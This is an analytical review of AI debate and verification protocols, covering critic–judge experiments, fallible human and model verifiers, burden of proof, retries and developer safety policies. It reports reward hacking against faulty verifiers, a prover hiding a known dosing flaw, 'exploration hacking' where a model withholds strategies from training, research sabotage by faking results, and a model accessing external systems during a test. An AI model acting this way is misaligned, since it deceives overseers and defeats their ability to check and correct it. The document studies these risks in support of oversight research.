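| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 (puzzles) | 70% → 47% | 4% → 1% |
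| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B (code) | 61% → 33% | 5% → 5% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B (code) | 42% → 42% | 7% → 5% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B (code) | 38% → 43% | 16% → 12% |

In the first three pairings, the critic greatly reduced false acceptance without increasing false rejection. A judge could not achieve this just by becoming more sceptical. But the Opus judge still accepted nearly half of the wrong answers.

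Unlike the critics that Kenton and colleagues had trained to win, these critics left most correct answers alone, objecting to between 1% and 16% of them depending on the pairing. The two experiments also used different tasks and models, so they do not show how much of this contrast comes from the training and how much from the freedom to agree.

According to Elasky and colleagues, a critic helps if it can tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge can and the judge checks what the critic says. Both conditions held in the first three pairings and neither held in the last two. The gpt-oss judge checked less when there was a critic. It did its own verification in 31% of the correct verdicts that Elasky and colleagues reviewed from debates, compared with 82% without a critic.

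In one of these debates, the critic correctly pointed out that a program gave the wrong output when its input was zero. The judge replied that the program had a special rule for zero, though it had none, and accepted the program with 99% confidence. The judge had all the information it needed but described the code without reading it carefully.

Five pairings are too few to separate the two conditions from each other or from general ability, since the first three pairings also used the most capable models. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a later post by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, adds a mathematics setting and describes the pattern as a minimum level of ability that the judge needs. Debate also seems to help less when the judge is very able. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the 35B Qwen judge with the 122B model, the benefit of debate shrank from 14 points to about 3 on a 100-point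 scale that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. The stronger judge could already find most of the errors by itself.

Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference in any of the pairings, so a single critique was as useful as a full debate. This is consistent with the benefit of replies in the DeepMind experiment, because a reply is most useful when a critic has learned to make things up and the judge cannot tell. Few of the objections here were made up.

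### Burdens in the judge's instructions

The judges' written instructions also determined who had to prove what. Kenton and colleagues told their judge to count a solution as incorrect if it cited an advanced result without a complete proof. Standard facts from undergraduate mathematics needed no proof, and the judge decided which results were advanced. The rule is a sensible precaution, because the prover might invent a theorem and the judge could not look it up.

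This puts an explicit burden on the prover and can cause false rejections by design. A prover that reached the right answer using a real but advanced theorem would lose if it left out the proof, and this would be a false rejection because the researchers measured accuracy by the final answer alone. The instructions included no rule for which side should win if the judge remained unsure for other reasons.

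In their programming tasks, Elasky and colleagues put the burden of proof on showing that a program was wrong rather than on showing that it was correct. The instructions told the judge to reject a program only if it could give a specific input on which the program failed, and to lean towards "correct" when in doubt. They also told it to work through an example itself and to treat the prover's defence as biased.

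A rule like this should make false rejections rare, but in some debates the judge made up a failing input, often making arithmetic mistakes as it did so, and rejected a correct program that both the prover and the critic had endorsed. The judge was required to have evidence before rejecting a program, but it produced that evidence itself and nobody checked it.

Elasky and colleagues then removed all four instructions. The 35B Qwen judge became much better at judging a prover without a critic, and its performance in debates hardly changed. But the gpt-oss judge became worse, partly because it more often gave its verdict in an unreadable format. Since they removed the instructions together, the test does not show the effect of the burden of proof alone.

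### People as judges

AI judges make it possible to run thousands of debates, but people might respond to debates differently than AI judges do. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, compared human and AI judges in five experiments with 507 people and more than 40 experiments with language models. The questions concerned ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, such as supersonic passenger aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements, one true and one false. Each had three turns of up to 100 words, and judges chose a statement before and after reading the debate.

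People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate. When a single adviser argued for one of the statements, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% to 48.8%). Debate therefore moved people towards the truth, although they started below the 50% expected from guessing and finished not far above it. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions the debate had not covered, but the rise in accuracy on these, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was not statistically significant.

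Among language models given no prior beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from about 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. The models already answered most questions correctly, so they had much less room to improve than the people did. The title therefore overstates the evidence that people are better than models at learning from a debate.

This design also cannot separate false acceptance from false rejection, because a judge who chooses the false statement also rejects the true one. Neither side wins by default. The study measures whether arguments for the truth are more persuasive than arguments against it, but not how a critic affects a prover that has to make its case alone.

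Carro and colleagues also tested panels of three to seven judges. For human judges, a weighted vote raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, the largest improvement in the study. For language models, no method of combining verdicts significantly improved accuracy, even with more judges. When a panel of similar models discussed a case, a lone judge with the right answer gave it up more often than a lone judge with the wrong answer corrected it. This happened even when the judges with the right answer had started out more confident. The pattern reversed in panels of different models.

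## Verifiers that make mistakes

The classical theorems assume that the verifier carries out every check correctly. A judge who miscalculates or believes a critic without checking breaks this assumption, as does a tired human reviewer. Zhang and colleagues drop the assumption and still prove a limit on false acceptance, using a model in which the AI system may answer a fair question inadequately and the person may misread a good answer.

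### A review that allows for human error

The person checks one detail at a time and rejects the claim as soon as a check fails. The person accepts the claim once enough checks have passed, and rejects it if the rounds run out first.

How many passes are enough depends on how much each one is worth. Let q be the highest probability that a false claim passes a check that the person carries out correctly, and let k be the lowest probability that the person does carry it out correctly. We can count on a false claim failing only when the person checks correctly and the check exposes the error, so the claim passes with probability at most

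1 − k(1 − q).

The person keeps an evidence score that starts at 1. Each pass multiplies the score by the inverse of this bound, and the person accepts the claim when the score reaches 1/d, where d is the highest acceptable probability of false acceptance. If d is 5%, the score has to reach 20.

The proof treats the score like the money of a gambler who stakes everything on each round at fair or worse odds. If she starts with £1, she has at most a one in twenty chance of ever holding £20, since otherwise she would come out ahead on average. When a claim is false, the score grows with each passed check, but the risk of losing everything at a failed check cancels or outweighs that growth. The one in twenty limit therefore holds over the whole review, however the AI system adapts its answers.

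The guarantee for true claims is weaker. Let a be the lowest probability that an honest AI system answers a question adequately. A true claim is certain to survive n checks only if every answer is adequate and the person makes no mistakes, so its guaranteed chance of acceptance is (ak)ⁿ. If the probabilities differ between rounds, the guaranteed chance is the product of each round's value of ak.

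Suppose the conference schedule from the earlier example has five requirements. A random draw then exposes a conflict at least one time in five, so q is 4/5. With d at 5% and adequate answers 99% of the time, the formulas give:

| The person checks correctly | A false claim passes one check, at most | Passes needed | A true claim gets accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 82% | 16 | 16% |
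| 99% of the time | 80.2% | 14 | 75% |

More careful checking saves only two passes, but it greatly reduces the risk of rejecting a true claim, because a single mistake anywhere in the review can cause a rejection. The last column gives a worst-case guarantee that counts every mistake as a rejection, though in practice some mistakes would still let a true claim pass its check.

The person could also look three times for each result and record the majority answer. If the mistakes were independent, this would raise reliability from 90% to 97.2% and the guarantee from 16% to 58%. But someone who misreads an ambiguous record once will probably misread it again.

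Random draws are a poor way to check a list of only five requirements. Checking each requirement twice takes ten checks. If the person checking is right 90% of the time, this would accept a false claim at most 1% of the time and a true claim at least 32% of the time. Both figures are better than those for 16 random draws. Random draws don't work better on a longer list, because more of them are needed. For a schedule with 100 requirements, Zhang and colleagues calculate that the same person would need 332 draws, and a true claim would almost never pass them all.

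They also let the person follow up on suspicious answers, as long as some share of the questions stays random. The follow-up questions may well catch errors, but they don't count towards acceptance, because the AI system's answers can influence which ones the person asks. If only a fifth of the questions are random, the number of passes needed rises from 332 to 1,663.

The limit on false acceptance now depends on k, which has to hold for every answer the AI system might give, including an accurate answer laid out so confusingly that people misread it. An average success rate from a user study would not establish this. If the designer assumes that people check correctly 99% of the time, but a person facing a deceptive prover does so only half the time, 14 passes could let a false claim through 23% of the time instead of 5%. Zhang and colleagues say that nobody has yet tested whether people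 can carry out such checks reliably. The limit also covers only one review of one claim. If an AI system keeps revising and resubmitting a bad schedule, the chance that at least one version is accepted could reach about 50% after 14 separate reviews.

### When smaller checks help

Random checks work better when each one has a good chance of exposing any error, however large the claim is. Suppose an AI system multiplies two 20-by-20 tables of numbers (matrices) and a person has to check the product. The person can redo the whole multiplication or use a random column of zeros and ones. To use the column, the person multiplies it by the second matrix, multiplies the result by the first, and compares the answer with the claimed product times the same column. If the product is wrong anywhere, the two results differ for at least half of all such columns, so q is 1/2.

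Redoing the multiplication is the better check on paper, because a wrong product never passes if the person makes no mistakes. But it is a long job. Zhang and colleagues model the person's reliability as

k = f × e^(−ℓ/r),

where f increases with effort and expertise, ℓ is the cognitive load of the check (how much the person must read and keep in mind), and r increases with expertise. They give both methods the same total effort, with targets of at most 5% false acceptance and at least 90% acceptance of true claims.

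| | A false claim gets accepted, at most | A true claim gets accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|
| One full multiplication | 6.2% | 93.8% |
| Five random columns | 3.3% | 91.1% |

Only the five small checks meet both targets. Splitting the work has two disadvantages for true claims, since each check gets a fifth of the effort and a mistake in any of the five can cause a rejection. Each small check therefore has to be about 98.9% reliable, compared with 95% for the large one. This is possible in this example because the load on each small check is less than a tenth as high. Four columns would leave false acceptance at 6.5%, and six would push the guarantee for true claims below 90%.

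Zhang and colleagues assume these loads. If the full multiplication were half as demanding as they suppose, it would meet both targets and do better than the small checks on true claims. Evidence from people is less encouraging. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments from 2020 in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on single steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable. A short step may still be hard to judge without the rest of the argument.

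### Language models as verifiers

When the verifier is a language model, we can at least measure how often it errs. *Trust but Verify* uses multiple-choice questions for its tests. The prover picks an answer and supports it with three to five separate claims. The verifier, which doesn't know the right answer, can accept the answer, reject it, or question the weakest claim, for up to 12 rounds. An answer counts as accepted only if the prover never changed it.

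One set of questions was GPQA Diamond, 198 graduate-level problems in biology, physics and chemistry. The other was 513 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which covers expert knowledge in many fields. Zhang and colleagues later split the results by whether the prover's first answer was right:

| Prover / verifier | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Accuracy of accepted answers | Accuracy of the rest |
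|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPQA Diamond** | | | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 / Haiku 4.5 | 15% | 67% | 93.5% | 51.1% |
| GPT-5.4 / GPT-5.4-mini | 4% | 54% | 97.6% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Flash-Lite | 3 of 8 | 57% | 97.3% | 90.7% |
| **Humanity's Last Exam** | | | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 / Haiku 4.5 | 32% | 25% | 15.2% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.5 / Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37% | 73% | 59.0% | 31.0% |

On GPQA Diamond, the first two verifiers accepted few wrong answers, but they failed to accept between a third and a half of the right ones. The accuracy of accepted answers can mislead. In the Gemini row it was 97.3%, but the prover was right so often that most of the answers the verifier rejected were also right.

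The Sonnet and Haiku pair had a gap of 42 points on GPQA Diamond but −7 on Humanity's Last Exam, where the answers Haiku accepted were right less often than the others. The difference could just about be due to chance, but there is no sign that Haiku's acceptance made an answer more likely to be right. *Trust but Verify* suggests that Haiku questioned claims it partly understood and accepted those it could not evaluate. A stronger pair still had a gap of 28 points on the same questions, though its verifier accepted more than a third of the wrong answers. For a third pair, Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, *Trust but Verify* reports a gap of 4 points, but Zhang and colleagues say the records lack the answer changes needed to calculate it.

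*Trust but Verify* presents the collapse as a warning sign that overseers could use without knowing the right answers. This seems wrong, because calculating the gap requires the right answers. An overseer who saw only Haiku's verdicts would have known that it accepted 31% of the answers, but couldn't have told from that figure that the accepted answers were no better than the rest.

Zhang and colleagues also told Sonnet the right answers to the GPQA questions and instructed it to defend wrong ones. Haiku accepted 6% of these defences, and 9% when Sonnet also knew that the verifier was a smaller model, a difference that could easily be chance. Both rates are lower than the 15% for Sonnet's sincere mistakes. However, the sincere mistakes fell on questions that were hard for Sonnet, and probably for Haiku too, while the deliberate ones also covered easy questions, so the lower rates don't show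 that lies are easier to catch than mistakes. Sonnet also had not been trained to fool Haiku.

A much simpler method did at least as well on GPQA Diamond. In the main comparison, Sonnet answered each question eight times. All eight answers agreed on 72% of the questions, and the agreed answer was right on 91.5% of those. The best version of the dialogue with Haiku reached 89.9% accuracy on 65% of the questions, with about six model calls per question instead of eight.

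### Accepting a proof only if every check passes

A verifier can also require several runs to agree before it accepts a proof. In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025) run a model several times on the same mathematical proof and reject the proof if any run finds a flaw. They chose this rule because flaws are easy to miss. If each run has a 30% chance of noticing a flaw, a majority of eight independent runs will notice it only about 6% of the time, but at least one will notice it 94% of the time. In their tests, majority voting made almost no difference, while the stricter rule kept improving as they added runs.

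Requiring every run of the verifier to accept a proof increases false rejections. If each run wrongly rejects 5% of correct proofs and the runs err independently, eight runs will reject about 34% of them (1 − 0.95⁸).

Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*, used the rule to grade AI-written proofs of university-level theorems. They trained a verifier on proofs that experts had annotated, ran it eight times on each new proof, and accepted the proof only if all eight runs did. Their results on 94 proofs look nothing like the arithmetic for independent errors:

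| | One run | Eight runs, if errors were independent | Eight runs, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid proofs accepted | 81.4% | 19% | 79.4% |
| Invalid proofs accepted | 23.0% | under 0.001% | 15.0% |

The errors of eight runs of one model are far from independent. The figures for invalid proofs are consistent with 15 out of 100 containing a flaw that this model never detects, and each run detecting a flaw in about nine tenths of the others. In that case, the first few runs find nearly every flaw the model can find, and a thousand more would still accept the same 15 proofs. The runs also mostly rejected the same valid proofs, so the rule led to few additional rejections of valid proofs. The drop of two percentage points amounts to fewer than two proofs.

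One response is to vary what each run checks. Huang and colleagues have the model check the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, stopping as soon as it finds an error. When GPT-5-mini checked 1,000 competition proofs this way, it caught 82% of the faulty ones, up from about 66% with a single reading, but it accepted 85% of the correct ones, down from 92%. This worked better than rereading the whole proof at the same cost.

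Using different models as judges helps less than one might hope. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of verifier errors in training, reports a finding that nine leading AI judges together provide only about two votes' worth of independent information. An added judge may also be too strict. On a larger set of 888 proofs, Kong and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid ones, nearly always because it treated conventional omissions or harmless notation as real errors. If every judge had to accept a proof, all 95 would fail whatever the other judges concluded. The smaller Intern-S2 rejected only 17 valid proofs, but it accepted 251 invalid ones, while GPT-5.5 accepted 112.

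Some apparent false rejections turn out to be correct. Huang and colleagues examined 20 proofs that GPT-5 had rejected and human annotators had marked as correct. By their own assessment, nine proofs contained critical errors that the annotators had missed, nine had minor slips, and GPT-5's objections to the other two were nonsense. For the much smaller Qwen3-30B, 18 out of 20 objections were nonsense. So the measured rate of false rejections is probably an overestimate for strong verifiers and about right for weak ones.

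### How verifier errors affect training

A verifier that gives rewards during training issues thousands of verdicts, and the model changes in response to them. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the verifier's error rate matters less than whether the model can find an error and reproduce it.

If a verifier's errors are random, their effect on training depends largely on the share of correct answers it accepts minus the share of incorrect answers it accepts. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) calls this difference J and derives that the model improves when J is positive, because correct answers then receive more reward on average. The model drifts when J is zero and gets worse when J is negative. Haiku's verdicts on Humanity's Last Exam give a J of about −0.07, so random errors at those rates would make a model worse.

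Models can learn even when the verifier makes many random errors. In one study in the review, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still climbed from 5% to 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% under correct rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed 30%, so tolerance varies by model. At the same J, false acceptances did slightly more damage than false rejections. In a programming experiment, models scored 14.6 when most errors were false acceptances and 16.0 when most were false rejections, compared with 20.8 with no errors.

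The two kinds of error differ far more when they follow a pattern. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and built faults into the verifier. One faulty verifier accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly". The model learned to open with that word and then do the sum more or less properly, but it had little reason to improve further. Gupta and Joshi give its final accuracy as 64%, against 86% with a correct verifier. Another faulty verifier accepted any answer containing "python". The model learned to write what looked like a Python program, followed by an invented output, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%.

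Both faults reward a useless word, but answers that open with "Certainly" tend to contain sound arithmetic, while answers that mention Python tend not to. How often the model used the word before training also mattered, because a harmful pattern that was rare at the start usually disappeared before the model could learn to exploit it.

Lowering a verifier's error rate can make the model less accurate. Egashira and colleagues first used a verifier that accepted any answer within a certain distance of the correct one, and the model's progress stalled. They then had the verifier accept errors on only one side, which halved the range of wrong answers it accepted. The model ended up less accurate than before, probably because the verifier now pushed it towards consistent overestimates or underestimates.

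Patterned false rejections did much less harm. In the most extreme test, the verifier rejected every answer written in English, which at first included nearly all the correct ones. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repeated English words that confused the language detector. Both models still learned the arithmetic, but later than usual. A model that loses its reward for one kind of correct answer can learn to give another. If the verifier rejects every answer in a whole subject, there is no other kind to give, and the model learns nothing there. Ordinary false rejections also lower performance. In another study in the review, a model trained with a rule-based checker scored 51.8, and repairing the checker's false rejections raised this to 54.5.

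Training searches for anything that earns a reward, so a single reproducible false acceptance can ruin it, just as a single successful cheating strategy breaks soundness. An average error rate measured on answers from before training is weak evidence about whether such a false acceptance or strategy exists. In one case in the review, an AI judge tended to approve answers that began like careful reasoning, and by the end of training 94% of the model's outputs were the phrase "Thought Process:".

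Verifiers in practice don't always fail this way. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined software tests that let some faulty programs pass. About half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs. Yet the share of false acceptances did not grow during training in any of three model families, and in one it shrank. According to Gupta and Joshi, the weak tests raised the training reward by about 8 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.2. The tests still favoured correct programs overall, and the models did not find a trick that worked across many tasks.

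Developers can't easily tell in advance which case they are in. Egashira and colleagues introduced their faults deliberately, in a single arithmetic task. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, mostly for mathematics. Verifiers may also get worse as the models they check get better. In one study that did not involve training, a verifier without access to the right answers rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one.

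Occasional access to a correct verifier helps, but how much it helps depends on the fault. When Egashira and colleagues used a correct verifier in every tenth training step, models that would have stalled kept improving. They needed it in every second step to prevent a collapse. In most cases, the model still produced the trigger and learned to combine it with correct answers.

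## Choosing which claim an AI system must prove

Soundness limits false acceptance only for the claim the verifier is asked to check. Suppose an AI system has written the control software for an insulin pump, and a hospital has a protocol that accepts false claims at most 5% of the time. The hospital can refuse to use the code until a prover shows that it is safe, or use it unless a prover shows that it is unsafe.

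| | The prover must show "this code is safe" | The prover must show "this code is unsafe" |
|---|---|---|
| **False acceptance (at most 5%)** | The hospital uses unsafe code | The hospital discards safe code |
| **False rejection (no limit if the prover doesn't cooperate)** | The hospital discards safe code | The hospital uses unsafe code |
| **No proof arrives** | The code stays out of use | The code goes into use |

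The protocol is the same in both columns, but its 5% limit applies to the chance of approving bad software in the first and of rejecting good software in the second. If a hospital reports a 5% soundness error without naming the claim, patients can't use that figure to judge their safety.

The two claims also need different proofs. A single blood sugar reading that makes the pump deliver ten times the right dose proves that the code is unsafe, and the hospital can confirm it by running the code. A proof of safety has to cover every reading. So the rule that protects patients better also requires the harder proof, and honest provers with safe code will fail more often under that rule. The hospital could offer to check either proof, but it would still have to decide what to do when it receives neither.

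### Warnings that a prover keeps to itself

Suppose the AI system has noticed that its code gives the wrong dose when a sensor drops out, but doesn't report it. The hospital won't use the code if it requires a proof of safety first, but will use it if it requires a proof of danger before rejecting code. No protocol can force the system to reveal the flaw, because the system can always send the messages it would have sent if it had noticed nothing.

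Rewarding the system for each fault it proves may help, but training can reinforce only what the system tries. The UK AI Security Institute discusses "exploration hacking", in which a model avoids certain high-reward strategies so that training does not reinforce them. One of its examples is a debater that never uses some good counterarguments, to keep people from learning about them.

A critic with opposed incentives can fill this gap if it can find the fault, gains more by reporting it than by staying silent, and does not coordinate with the prover. The verifier must also be able to check the critic's warning. Coordination is hard to rule out when one model plays both sides, as in UK AISI's proposal, because a model that conceals some kind of fault as prover may also conceal it as critic. UK AISI suggests testing for this by freezing one debater and training the other further. If the frozen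 debater's reward hardly falls, the earlier training probably didn't leave strong counterarguments unused. But a model that held back in the first round of training could hold back in the second, and UK AISI says nobody yet knows how to get robust guarantees.

A critic can also fail to object because it shares the prover's mistake. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which describes AI tools for research in economic theory, uses one AI system to attack results that another has helped to produce. The paper warns that a verifier's failure to break a claim does not certify it, and that a flawed lemma both systems accept would go undetected.

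A critic's silence is stronger evidence that a program is correct when the critic catches a larger share of faulty programs. Suppose 10% of programs are faulty and the critic never objects to a good one. If it catches 80% of the faulty programs, a program it doesn't object to has about a 2% chance of being faulty. If it catches only 20%, the chance is about 8%. An overseer who accepts everything the critic doesn't object to therefore needs to know how often the critic catches the faults that this particular prover produces.

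### What a rejection costs

Requiring a proof avoids that dependence but leads to more rejections. Suppose developers submit 1,000 programs, 20 of them faulty. If the verifier rejects each program unless the prover convinces it that the program is correct, it accepts 5% of the faulty programs and 80% of the good ones. If it instead accepts each program unless a critic objects, it accepts 40% of the faulty programs and 98% of the good ones.

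| | Faulty programs accepted | Good programs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Reject unless proved | 1 | 196 |
| Accept unless someone objects | 8 | about 20 |

The stricter rule rejects seven more faulty programs, but also about 176 more good ones. It is worth using if accepting one faulty program does more harm than rejecting about 25 good ones. That is surely true for insulin pumps but probably not for film recommendations.

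The harm from a false rejection depends on what happens next. In training, the model loses a useful example, but it can often learn from others. In deployment, a rejection may delay the work or pass the decision to a person. Under the stricter rule, that person would receive 215 programs, 19 of them faulty. Someone with time to read only 50 might approve the rest unread, and the company's actual rate of false acceptance could then exceed the limit.

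Stopping work can be expensive for developers too. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened safeguards, after an unreleased model accessed external systems during a test.

Rejecting a program can also be risky. If the program patches a flaw that attackers are already exploiting, rejecting it leaves the flaw open. The developer could then ask for a proof that the patched system is safer than the current one. Proving this is easier than proving that the patch is safe in every respect, and it is more relevant to the decision.

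### Trying again until the verifier accepts

Letting a rejected prover try again seems reasonable when false rejections do serious harm, but it also gives a prover with a false claim more chances to succeed. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, as with the bad schedule that an AI system keeps resubmitting, the chance of succeeding at least once in 14 attempts is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or about 51%.

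Retries can also increase the share of accepted claims that are false. Suppose a model gets 80 out of 100 programming tasks right on its first attempt and can never solve the other 20, and the tests pass 5% of wrong programs. After one attempt at each task, the programs that pass include 80 right ones and about one wrong one. After up to 14 attempts at each, they include the same 80 and about ten wrong ones.

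*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found this pattern in experiments with Llama models and human-written software tests. The models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts, and false acceptances were more likely on the harder tasks that remained. With a penalty for programs that passed the tests but contained bugs, further attempts soon brought smaller gains and then losses. *NOVA* (2026) derives a related result for AI systems that build on a growing store of accepted discoveries. If the rate of false acceptance stays fixed while genuine discoveries become rarer, invalid results can enter the store faster than new valid ones.

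The simplest remedy is to limit the number of attempts. Another is to make each attempt harder to pass. Dividing the 5% by 14 allows each attempt a false acceptance rate of about 0.36%, which keeps the total at or below 5%. If nobody knows how many attempts there will be, the verifier can allow 2.5% for the first, 1.25% for the second, and keep halving the rate for each later attempt. The total then stays below 5% however many attempts the prover makes.

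Retries counted this way can even help honest provers. In the schedule review, if the AI system answers adequately 99% of the time and the person checks correctly 99% of the time, a single attempt requires 14 passed checks and accepts a true claim at least 75% of the time. If the system gets two attempts, each with a 2.5% limit on false acceptance, each attempt requires 17 passed checks. The overall limit on false acceptance is still 5%, but a true claim is accepted at least 91% of the time if the attempts are independent and both have these error rates. This takes up to 34 checks instead of 14.

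The person who sets the limit on attempts has to count every one, including slightly edited versions of the program and submissions from other copies of the AI system. If the verifier is a fixed set of tests, a prover can also practise on a private copy until it passes, then submit once. This practice doesn't raise the chance of passing the real review if the verifier draws its checks at random each time.

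Some honest provers will fail no matter how many attempts they get. *VerifierBench* (2026) had language models write verifiers, which are programs that check the work of AI agents, and found that some rejected every solution to their task, right or wrong. In one batch of 222 verifiers, about a third rejected everything, and these caused more than 93% of the false rejections. A developer who measured only false acceptance would rate such a verifier as perfect, because it never accepts a false claim.

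### A safety case built on debate

UK AISI's 2025 safety case sketch applies these choices to a whole AI system. A safety case sets out the reasoning and evidence that a system is safe to use in a given setting. In this one, an AI company uses a slightly superhuman model for its own research. The model works in an offline data centre for about 12 hours, does what would take a person one to two weeks, and sends out a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre. The main danger is that the model sabotages the research, for example by faking results.

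The developer has to defend four claims:

| Claim | What the developer must supply | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training has made the model play the debate game close to optimally | A proof that good debaters exist at a realistic computing cost, signs that training has levelled off, and evidence that the model has not avoided rewarding strategies | Nobody knows how to get the last of these |
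| A model that plays this well is rarely wrong | A proof that the debate gives nearly the same result as hearing every possible argument, and tests of the human judgements behind it | Judges may share biases, and there is no evidence yet that small errors leave the result unchanged |
| The error rate stays low in use | Continued training on debates about the model's answers and actions, with checks that it is set up correctly | The model may do harm before the next update |
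| The remaining errors cannot cause unacceptable harm | An analysis of how many bad actions sabotage would take, and ideally outside checks that the developer follows the procedure | Subtly misleading statements could add up over many papers |

The AI system only has to win debates about its own work, and it proves none of the four claims. Theorists would have to supply those proofs, with help from threat experts on the last claim. Before anyone uses a paper, a version of the model trained as a checker debates it several times, and the developer discards the paper unless it passes every time. Questions whose arguments are too sensitive to small errors go unanswered. UK AISI regards leaving them unanswered as safe but not useful, as one would expect from a rule that rejects whatever the prover cannot establish.

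The case applies only where single errors are tolerable, because training limits how often the model is wrong, not how bad its worst error is. UK AISI assumes that each error does as much damage as an adversary could manage. If the model takes 1,000 actions in a run with a 1% error rate, we should expect about ten bad actions. That may be acceptable if sabotage takes 30 bad actions, but not if it takes one. The error rate also has to hold within each run, because an average of 1% over a hundred such runs would permit one run in which every action was bad. Continued training also requires that single errors be tolerable, because it corrects the model only after an error.

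UK AISI concludes that the argument is not strong with current techniques. It hopes to extend the argument to settings where one mistake could be catastrophic, for example by debating possible actions before the model takes them.

### What triggers a safeguard

Developers' own policies also have to specify what happens when the evidence is unclear. A safeguard can apply once somebody has found evidence of danger, once the developer expects danger, or whenever the developer lacks evidence of safety. If nobody knows how dangerous a model is, only the third rule is certain to trigger the safeguard.

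Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has moved between these triggers. In October 2024, Anthropic began requiring an "affirmative case" that its models were far enough from dangerous levels of capability, so a lack of evidence for safety counted against a model. In February 2026, it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but said that a crossing was becoming hard to rule out confidently. It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway, as it had promised to do for all future models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

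Under the version in force since July 2026, one way for Anthropic to meet the threshold is to "observe or expect" AI progress at double the usual rate, plausibly due in large part to automated research. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a November 10 filing in which the company said that it had met the threshold, basing this on what it expected "rather than on what we have observed from current models". As Zinner points out, evidence of faster progress arrives only after the research behind that progress, so waiting for observation could delay a safeguard until after it was needed.

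A claim about what is expected leaves more to the forecaster's discretion, but even observed data can be hard to judge. Anthropic's August report put the acceleration below a factor of two. METR, an independent evaluator with access to private data, found it plausible in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the company had already crossed the threshold by July 15. According to Zinner, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private report's figures, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed.

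Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to either prove its models safe or stop developing them. The company plans to log all critical development work, assess its models' alignment systematically and submit its risk reports to outside review. Its policy recommends that every frontier developer make a "strong argument" that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to following such recommendations unilaterally. Its promise to delay development until it has such an argument covers only some situations, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build a comparable model. If its evidence about competitors is unclear, that particular promise does not apply.

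Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which the company was rewriting in August 2026, the developer has to show that its safeguards are good enough only after somebody has established that the model is dangerous. Once a model reaches a "High" level of capability, OpenAI does not deploy it until safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the risks. At the "Critical" level, the requirement also covers development. OpenAI has acted in anticipation too, and describes strengthening safeguards in June 2025 as its models approached the High level in biology.

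### Whether to require proof of safety

A rule triggered by evidence of danger gives developers a reason not to look for it. The developer has the model, the training records and the staff to test them, while outsiders see what it chooses to share. If the developer must prove safety before release, untested models stay unreleased, and hiding a bad result doesn't by itself earn permission. Requiring proof of safety also suits harms that nobody can undo, because a developer can release a delayed model later. The Decoder reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants AI models to pass technical inspections before release, as aircraft do.

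Useful systems may be unable to pass a strict rule. Aircraft inspectors know fairly well what a safe aircraft looks like, but UK AISI does not think anyone can currently make a strong alignment argument from its own sketch. Some knowledge may also be hard to prove this way. An experienced researcher's sense of which experiment is worth running comes from many past examples, and UK AISI doubts that debaters could always defend such judgements step by step. Where they can't, a strict rule would reject good advice along with bad.

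Developers today can offer only weaker arguments. The August 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe, pervasive and undiscovered misalignment is "very unlikely" in its models. In two of the four claims supporting this conclusion, the wording is only "somewhat unlikely". Several independent arguments can justify more confidence than any one of them, but how much more depends on whether the same mistake could undermine them all.

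Developers add that a strict rule could stop careful companies while others continue. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. A company that sells AI has an interest in this conclusion. Still, the point about competitors is a serious objection to a rule that binds only one company, but a much weaker objection to a rule that binds them all. Amodei supports legal requirements for risk assessment, testing and limits on the speed of AI development.

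Regulators could also ask for proof of a narrower claim than "this system is safe". Anthropic's policy suggests that early arguments against sabotage may rest mainly on what a model is unable to do, which testers can check more easily than what it is inclined to do. Such arguments work only until models acquire those abilities. UK AISI's sketch instead restricts what a capable model is allowed to do, by confining it to an offline data centre and releasing one paper at a time.

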